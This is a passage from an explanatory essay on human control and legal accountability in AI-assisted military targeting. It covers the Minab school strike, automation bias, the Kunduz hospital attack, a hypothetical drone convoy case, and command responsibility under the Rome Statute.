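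A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that is not how long a reviewer spent on each target. Fifty reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift, could have given each target 36 minutes. The published figures don't include the number of reviewers or the time they took, so we can't tell from them whether human approval meant anything. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that members of Congress asked whether a person had verified the school as a target.

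The main targeting database still listed the school as a military site, a mistake that was years old. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the building was part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards in 2013, but that satellite pictures showed a fence and a separate entrance by 2016. An American intelligence analyst noted some of the changes in 2019, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), but in a system not connected to the main database.

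CNN reported in July that the targeting system had contained alerts that some records needed checking, and that senior commanders disregarded the alerts to move faster. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarises the report, which relies on three unnamed sources. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening sites first, and had not updated those of all the fixed sites when the attacks began.

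### What part did AI play?

Early reports on the Iran school strike played down the role of AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people rather than software, and Just Security noted that officials thought an error by an AI targeting system was unlikely. A later Bloomberg investigation, relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, gave AI a larger role. In Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

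The US military's use of AI to help with targeting in this campaign is therefore well established, but nobody has established that AI put the school on the list or chose it for attack. The inquiry reportedly found what psychologists would call an omission error, in which the staff took the lack of a warning from the machine as a sign that the data were sound. A person on guard against bad recommendations could easily miss this kind of automation bias, because there is no recommendation to question.

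CNN's report that people ignored a computer's warnings and Bloomberg's report that people trusted a computer to warn them could both be true, although they seem to conflict. The warnings were attached to the target records, and staff who relied on Maven may never have seen them, or may have assumed that somebody else had dealt with them. Checking this would require the inquiry's report. Investigators sent findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN article that Egypt Independent reprinted, but the Pentagon still had not published them in October. The Straits Times reports that officials intended to wait at least until after the November elections, and that both houses of Congress were considering rules to force the report's release.

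Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Its report isn't binding and concerns the attack as a whole more than the software.

If CNN's sources are right, people did make the decisive choice at Minab. Commanders knew that some records were out of date and could have ordered a check, but they went ahead. They could hardly blame an opaque machine, since the alerts were clear. The sailors who fired the missiles presumably received coordinates and had no way to look at the building, so making them approve the launch a second time would have added nothing.

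### What gives people real influence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from cases that investigators or reporters studied because something had gone badly wrong. It can show how people lose influence over a decision, but not how much each cause contributes.

A delay would probably have corrected the Tornado's label without special insight from anyone. About three minutes passed between the computer's classification and the aircraft's destruction, according to The Cove. But more time helps only if people can learn something new during it. At Minab, the military had almost seven years after the analyst's note, and the information never reached the people who needed it.

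Workload is easier to plan for. The Cipher Brief article reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people then validate. Spending five minutes on each would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40-hour weeks. At 20 seconds each, two people could do it. An army that assigns two people to the job has chosen the 20-second check, even if its rules require careful examination. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had reportedly shrunk from ten people to one before the war with Iran, though SAN adds that officials later restored a few posts. The people who make such cuts influence each later approval without being named on any strike order.

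The interface matters because an operator of a remote system sees the world only through it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that an interface gives people control only if it is easy to use, it lets them monitor and override the system, and they have trained on it. Puscas shares Wood's concern that explanations on the display can hinder an operator as well as help. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

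A Patriot crew cannot redesign their screen in the minute before they fire. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), confusing interfaces often result from procurement in which soldiers first try the software in the final tests, when it is too late to change the basic design. This supports the view that makers and buyers share responsibility. Commanders are then less responsible for the screen itself, but they can still find out what it omits and give their crews another source of information.

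How much experience crews have depends partly on personnel policy. According to The Cove's article, researchers who studied the Patriot cases found that the Army moved people between posts too often for crews to build the expertise they needed. It takes several years to learn when such a system is likely to be wrong. A certificate that someone can operate the system is weak evidence of whether they would ever overrule it.

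Leadership may matter most, because leaders set many of the other conditions. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system. At Minab, the president's order for an overwhelming opening attack reportedly shortened the time for finalising targets, and commanders then put speed ahead of the alerts. In both cases subordinates had the formal power to object, but everything their superiors had told them discouraged it. An officer who wants subordinates to question a machine has to tell them so beforehand and accept the delays. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

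Armies could measure this influence directly. Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether the screeners notice. A headquarters could likewise mix 50 targets it knows to be false with 950 sound ones, with a safeguard against anyone attacking the false ones. A team that approved all the sound targets and caught 45 of the false ones would approve 95.5% of the list, while a second team that caught only two would approve 99.8%. Someone who saw only those rates might think both teams were rubber-stamping, or that neither was, though only the first team would be making much difference to who gets attacked.

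### Who decided to attack the convoy?

Unlike the Patriot officer, the convoy pilot had no reason to fear that waiting would be fatal, unless the convoy could shoot back. So the attack looks more like the pilot's own decision, if waiting could have gained something, such as a view of the road.

The commander may have settled before take-off how much the pilot could decide. Suppose the commander ordered the pilot to attack within a minute of any "military" label and to cover 60 kilometres of road on one tank of fuel. The pilot would have had a formal choice but hardly any opportunity to use it, so most of the decision to trust the drones would have been the commander's. If the commander had instead allowed fuel for a second pass and told the pilot that nobody would complain about a missed target, a pilot who attacked on the label alone would have made far more of the decision. If headquarters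 had demanded 40 attacks by nightfall and refused the extra fuel, an investigator should ask the people there what they expected the pilot to check.

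## Can a court convict the commander?

Suppose an inquiry finds that the convoy commander left the pilot so little time and fuel that the decision to trust the drones was mostly the commander's. Superiors could end the commander's career on that finding, and the state might owe reparation. That finding would not be enough for a criminal conviction, because the prosecution has to prove a defined crime and, for war crimes, usually what the accused knew or intended.

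The most widely used definitions are in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which is meant to complement national courts. Australia, whose Loyal Wingman project inspired the convoy case, belongs to the court, but the United States does not. To convict a commander, a prosecutor must prove either that the commander took part in the crime or that the commander bears command responsibility for a crime that subordinates committed.

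### Intending to attack civilians

Article 8 of the statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are taking no direct part in hostilities. The prosecution must prove that somebody directed an attack, that its object was civilians, and that the attacker intended them to be its object. It must also prove a link to an armed conflict, which is obvious in the convoy case.

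The pilot attacked vehicles carrying refugees but believed that the convoy was military, so the pilot lacked the required intention. Article 32 excuses a mistake of fact if it means that the accused lacked the required state of mind. The mistake has to be genuine but doesn't have to be reasonable, although judges may doubt that the accused really held an absurd belief.

A separate crime covers attacks that the attacker knows will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. This doesn't apply to the pilot either, because the pilot expected no civilians in the convoy.

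The commander did not fire the weapon, so the prosecutor would turn to Article 25, which covers people who order a crime or commit it "through another person", even if that other person is innocent. A commander who knew that the lorries held refugees, and let a deceived pilot attack them, could be guilty although the pilot was not. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, reports a proposal by the lawyer Paola Gaeta to extend this idea to autonomous weapons, with the machine in place of the innocent person. A court would have to stretch the word "person" to accept this, and Article 22 requires judges to read definitions strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The prosecutor would not need this theory if the commander deliberately launched a weapon at refugees, because he would have attacked them himself.

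### Is it enough to take the risk?

Few commanders want to kill refugees, so a more realistic accusation is that the commander knew the drones might mislabel civilian lorries and flew the mission anyway. Criminal lawyers call this recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk.

Under Article 30, the ICC's general standard, a person intends a consequence if he or she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The word "will" requires more than awareness that the consequence may occur. Zamani concludes that the standard excludes recklessness, and says that the court confirmed this in its case against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Other lawyers go further and think that unlawful attacks require direct intent, meaning that the attacker must have been trying to hit civilians.

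Some legal authority supports convicting a commander for recklessness. Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and the older Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In 2003, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" includes recklessness. A national court that followed this ruling could convict a commander whom the ICC would acquit.

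This choice could change the verdict in the earlier example of a road full of refugees, where 72% of the drones' "military" labels were wrong. Suppose the commander knew that figure and ordered attacks on ten labelled vehicles in ten different places. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten labels were right would be about three in a million, so the commander would know that the attacks would hit civilians. If the vehicles were in a single convoy, the labels would likely be right or wrong together, so the chance of hitting refugees might be nearer 72%. Ordering that attack would be reckless, but it is hard to say that the commander knew refugees *would* die. If the crime requires direct intent, even the ten separate attacks may not qualify, because the commander was hoping to hit the enemy.

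### Kunduz, where no machine chose the target

The 2015 attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz shows what can happen after people make a mistake with conventional weapons. An American AC-130 gunship fired on the hospital for about half an hour on 3 October and killed 42 people. US Central Command's investigation, published the following April, found that the crew had been looking for a building that Taliban fighters had seized. They had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and an equipment failure stopped them from sending video or receiving electronic messages. The coordinates they received led them to an open field, so they picked the nearest large building that seemed to match the description. Staff at headquarters had the list and the hospital's coordinates but did not notice that the hospital was on the list.

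The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. General Joseph Votel, who headed Central Command, said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had known the building was a hospital. Sixteen service members, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary measures ranging from removal from command to counselling and retraining, but nobody faced criminal charges. Médecins Sans Frontières denied that a lack of intent settled the matter, and its objection has merit if recklessness is enough for a war crime.

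If no court convicted anyone after the convoy attack, that alone would not show that the drones had created a responsibility gap, because a case involving a crewed aircraft backed by a headquarters had ended in much the same way.

But Kunduz doesn't prove that the law couldn't have produced a conviction, because military authorities decided against charges and no court ever ruled on the evidence. Under American military law, a court-martial can convict someone of dereliction of duty for neglect, without any intention to harm civilians. The sentence is far lighter than for a war crime, but it is still a conviction. A prosecutor could consider the same charge against a convoy commander who never read the drones' test reports.

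### Liability for somebody else's crime

The 1945 trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita shaped the doctrine of command responsibility. An American military commission convicted the Japanese general for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. Additional Protocol I later put the principle into a treaty. Article 87 requires commanders to make their forces aware of their obligations, and to prevent, suppress and report breaches. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve a superior of responsibility if the superior knew about it, or had information that should have led to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures to stop or punish it.

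Article 28 of the Rome Statute turns this into a form of criminal liability. For a military commander, the prosecution must prove that:

1. the accused had effective command or authority, and control, over certain forces;
2. those forces committed a crime that the court can try;
3. the accused knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
4. the accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it for investigation;
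5. the crime resulted from the accused's failure to control the forces properly.

The "should have known" standard requires much less knowledge than Article 30, because it can cover a commander who was merely negligent. The Protocol's wording is less strict on commanders because it depends on information they already had. In 2001, the appeal judges at the Yugoslav tribunal held that failing to seek information was not enough by itself for liability. Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, takes the stricter view that commanders have a duty to seek out information reasonably available to them. The Protocol's wording would be more favorable to an officer who never asked how often the drones made mistakes.

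Command responsibility is difficult to apply to opaque machines because the prosecutor must first establish that there was a subordinate and a crime. The doctrine otherwise seems to suit such machines, since the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the commander wanted or expected anyone to die.

### A subordinate that commits no crime

In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro argues that command responsibility depends on a relationship between individuals, and that controlling a weapon is different from controlling a person. An officer controls a lieutenant through orders, discipline and the threat of punishment, all of which assume that the lieutenant could choose to disobey. The officer controls a drone by choosing its settings and deciding whether to launch it. The officer also cannot report a drone to the competent authorities for prosecution, since the ICC tries only natural persons.

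Software also cannot commit the war crime of attacking civilians, which requires intent, and the convoy drones had none. Zamani reports that Gabriel Hallevy would let courts find a kind of intent in a system's code and hold the system liable, much as some countries prosecute companies. That would require new law, and convicting the drones would still be an odd way to hold their commander responsible.

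Some writers still expect command responsibility to cover machines. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) first argues that the doctrine fails when applied to these weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later argues that it can reach a commander who deploys one with foreseeable, serious defects. The later claim works as a proposal, but as a reading of Article 28 it replaces "forces" with "system", which Article 22 makes hard for a judge to do. Comparing a machine to a subordinate may help an officer write better orders for it, but the comparison is of little use to a prosecutor.

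But a human-machine team also includes human subordinates, such as the convoy pilot. If the pilot had seen children on the lorries and fired anyway, the pilot would have committed a war crime. A commander who should have known that pilots did this, and did nothing, could be convicted under Article 28. In the actual case, the pilot was honestly mistaken and committed no crime. The commander therefore had no crime to prevent, and the prosecution fails however careless the commander was.

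### Three convoy commanders

The result depends on what the commander knew, which differs across three hypothetical versions of the case. In all three, the commander's orders let the pilot attack based on the label alone, and the pilot honestly believes the label.

The first commander has read a test report showing how often the drones mislabel civilian lorries, and knows that refugees are using the road. The second could have obtained the same report but never asked for it. The third asked, and received accurate results from tests on similar roads, where the drones had never mislabelled a civilian lorry.

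| What the prosecution must prove | Knew the error rate | Should have known it | Could not have known it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct liability** | | | |
| The attack was on civilians | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The commander's orders led to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The commander intended to hit civilians | No if the court requires direct intent; arguable if civilian deaths were practically certain | No | No |
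| Or, where recklessness is enough, the commander knowingly took an unjustified risk | Probably | No, unless the commander suspected the answer and avoided it | No |
| **Command responsibility** | | | |
| The commander had control over a subordinate | Yes, the pilot | Yes, the pilot | Yes, the pilot |
| The subordinate committed a crime | No | No | No |
| The commander knew or should have known of the crime | There was no crime to know of | There was no crime to know of | There was no crime to know of |
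| The commander failed to take reasonable measures | Only in the ordinary sense: no visual check | Only in the ordinary sense: no request for the report | No |
| The crime resulted from poor control of the forces | There was no crime | There was no crime | There was no crime |

Only the commander who knew the error rate is in much danger of a war crimes conviction, and mainly in a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt. Even then, the defence could argue that the risk was justified, for example because the convoy seemed to be carrying rockets towards a town and there was no time to look more closely.

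Article 28 doesn't cover the commander who never asked, because the danger came from a machine's errors instead of a subordinate's crimes. This is the most surprising result, because "should have known" was written for this kind of negligence. Article 28 would apply if the same officer had ignored signs that pilots were murdering civilians. The law therefore has a gap in one of the cases where most people would want to blame the commander.

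Nobody should convict the commander who could not have known, though that excuse covers only the first attack.

### Miller's definition of control

Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in 2021, also wanted to use command responsibility to define "meaningful human control". He thought the term was too ambiguous to be a legal duty, since one state could take it to mean direct control of every action while another took it to mean carrying out the commander's intent. Commanders already have duties under the law of war even though they don't control each pull of a trigger, so Miller would define meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to fulfil those duties. A weapon's designers would have to make sure that commanders can understand its capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces, can restrict at least when and where it operates, and can investigate effectively when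 it does something unexpected.

His example is an imaginary weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a human would. A commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep people out. Attack helicopters would then be free to support the infantry in the towns, where human pilots are better at telling fighters from civilians. To use the weapon nearer a town, the commander might need to mark hospitals and religious buildings as places it must not fire on, or have a person supervise it. If the law requires supervision on a particular mission, the commander must also be able to set the weapon in advance to stop attacking if jamming cuts it off from its supervisor.

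This definition is useful because it ties the amount of control to an error rate and a place, both of which officers can discuss before a mission. The same reasoning applies to the convoy drones, although they were not autonomous weapons.

The definition is more convincing than what Miller says about punishment. He accepts that a commander who used a weapon as tested, with all reasonable limits in place, is not liable for an action nobody could have foreseen, just as nobody is liable when an unexpected fault sends a guided bomb astray. But he thinks this exemption applies only to the first incident. The commander must then have it investigated and take steps to prevent another, and one who carries on regardless could be criminally liable. Miller bases this on Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol and Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which deal with breaches and crimes by people, and he doesn't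 explain how they cover a malfunction. A prosecutor would do better to argue that the commander who carried on was reckless, where recklessness is enough for a conviction.

Machine-learning software can also surprise people more than once, for different reasons. It might mislabel lorries in May because of mud and in June because of a new kind of tarpaulin. Michael Meier, the Army's senior civilian adviser on the law of war, gave Miller a more workable test: "It all comes down to whether the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable." Full confidence hardly seems reasonable after one unexplained error over a refugee road. Miller says that if investigators can't find out why a weapon acted as it did, commanders will probably have to restrict its use severely or stop using it.

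### Heller and Bo on unpunished mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks critics expect more of machines than of soldiers. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he points out that a soldier who attacks a vehicle he genuinely mistakes for an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. He argues that an accountability gap for autonomous weapons should therefore worry us only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets than people do, which would leave fewer deaths unpunished.

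Kunduz supports Heller's point about soldiers. Whether the gap would be larger with drones depends on how we measure it. Suppose all-human crews wrongly attack 20 civilian convoys during a campaign, two of them deliberately. Courts could convict for those two, and the other 18 would go unpunished. Crews with drones wrongly attack only ten, all by mistake. The number of unpunished attacks falls from 18 to ten, but their share of all wrongful attacks rises from 90% to 100%. Heller is counting attacks, and if we have to choose between the measures, fewer dead civilians surely matters more, though a critic would also be right that nobody answers for any of the ten attacks.

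Bo replies in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that the comparison is misleading because armed forces mostly plan to use human-machine teams. Teaming is the default approach in Britain's defence AI strategy. A team's errors often can't be separated into human and machine ones. Engineers choose the training data, the software shapes what an officer believes, and the officer's mistake may follow from both. Reliable statistics on how often people choose the wrong target are also scarce, so Bo doubts that anyone could make the comparison even without this problem.

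Bo also argues that mistakes need not go unpunished. They do so partly because the law mainly criminalises intended harm, and partly because governments lack the will to pursue other cases. Bo cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can believe somebody else was at fault. Software gives them one more thing to blame. Bo wants the law to recognise mistakes that come from the whole system, and expects prosecutors to rely more on failures to supervise and on risks the accused could foresee. Programmers and the officials who review new weapons might also face charges.

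Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that teams need study but says this can be overstated, because some states, especially poorer ones, will use the weapons as direct replacements for soldiers. He treats the rest as a question of fact. He argues that software that helps soldiers identify targets more accurately "enables" them more than it hampers them. In his view, automation bias matters only when the software is wrong, and the danger when it is right is that people ignore it. He says a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that using it would comply with the law at least as well as using soldiers in that situation.

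Heller's reply is partly right, because an army can compare crews that have drones with crews that don't, and it doesn't need to separate human errors from machine errors to do so. But the convoy pilot had to decide about one label, and he could not have learned from an average whether that label was wrong. Heller also doesn't address Bo's proposal to change the law. Even if drones halved the number of mistakes, we would still have to decide whether to punish a commander who knew about the remaining mistakes and ordered no checks.

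### What a new crime would change

Courts have had little chance to develop the law. Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system. The Lieber Institute's March 2026 article discusses the obstacles to prosecution but cites no case. A case could still exist, since a court-martial might attract little attention or take place in secret.

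Bo looks to civilian accidents for a hint of what courts might do, and finds the pattern Elish called a moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on a human operator who had limited control over the system. For example, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. If military cases followed the same pattern, the convoy pilot would be more likely to face charges than the commander, the testers or anyone at headquarters.

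States could make it a crime to attack civilians recklessly. An amendment to the ICC's list of war crimes would bind only the states that accepted it, and would not apply to earlier attacks. A parliament could change its own country's law sooner. Either way, the crime should cover attacks carried out by people as well as by machines, so that crews like the one at Kunduz would also have to justify the risks they took.

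The new crime would make it much easier to convict a commander who knew the drones' error rate. It would not cover a commander who never asked, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. Officers would soon notice that they could avoid prison by leaving the test report unread. To remove that incentive, a parliament would also have to make it an offence to send such a system into action without finding out how often it is wrong. That offence could carry a lighter sentence, and a prosecutor could prove it without explaining how the drones reached their label.
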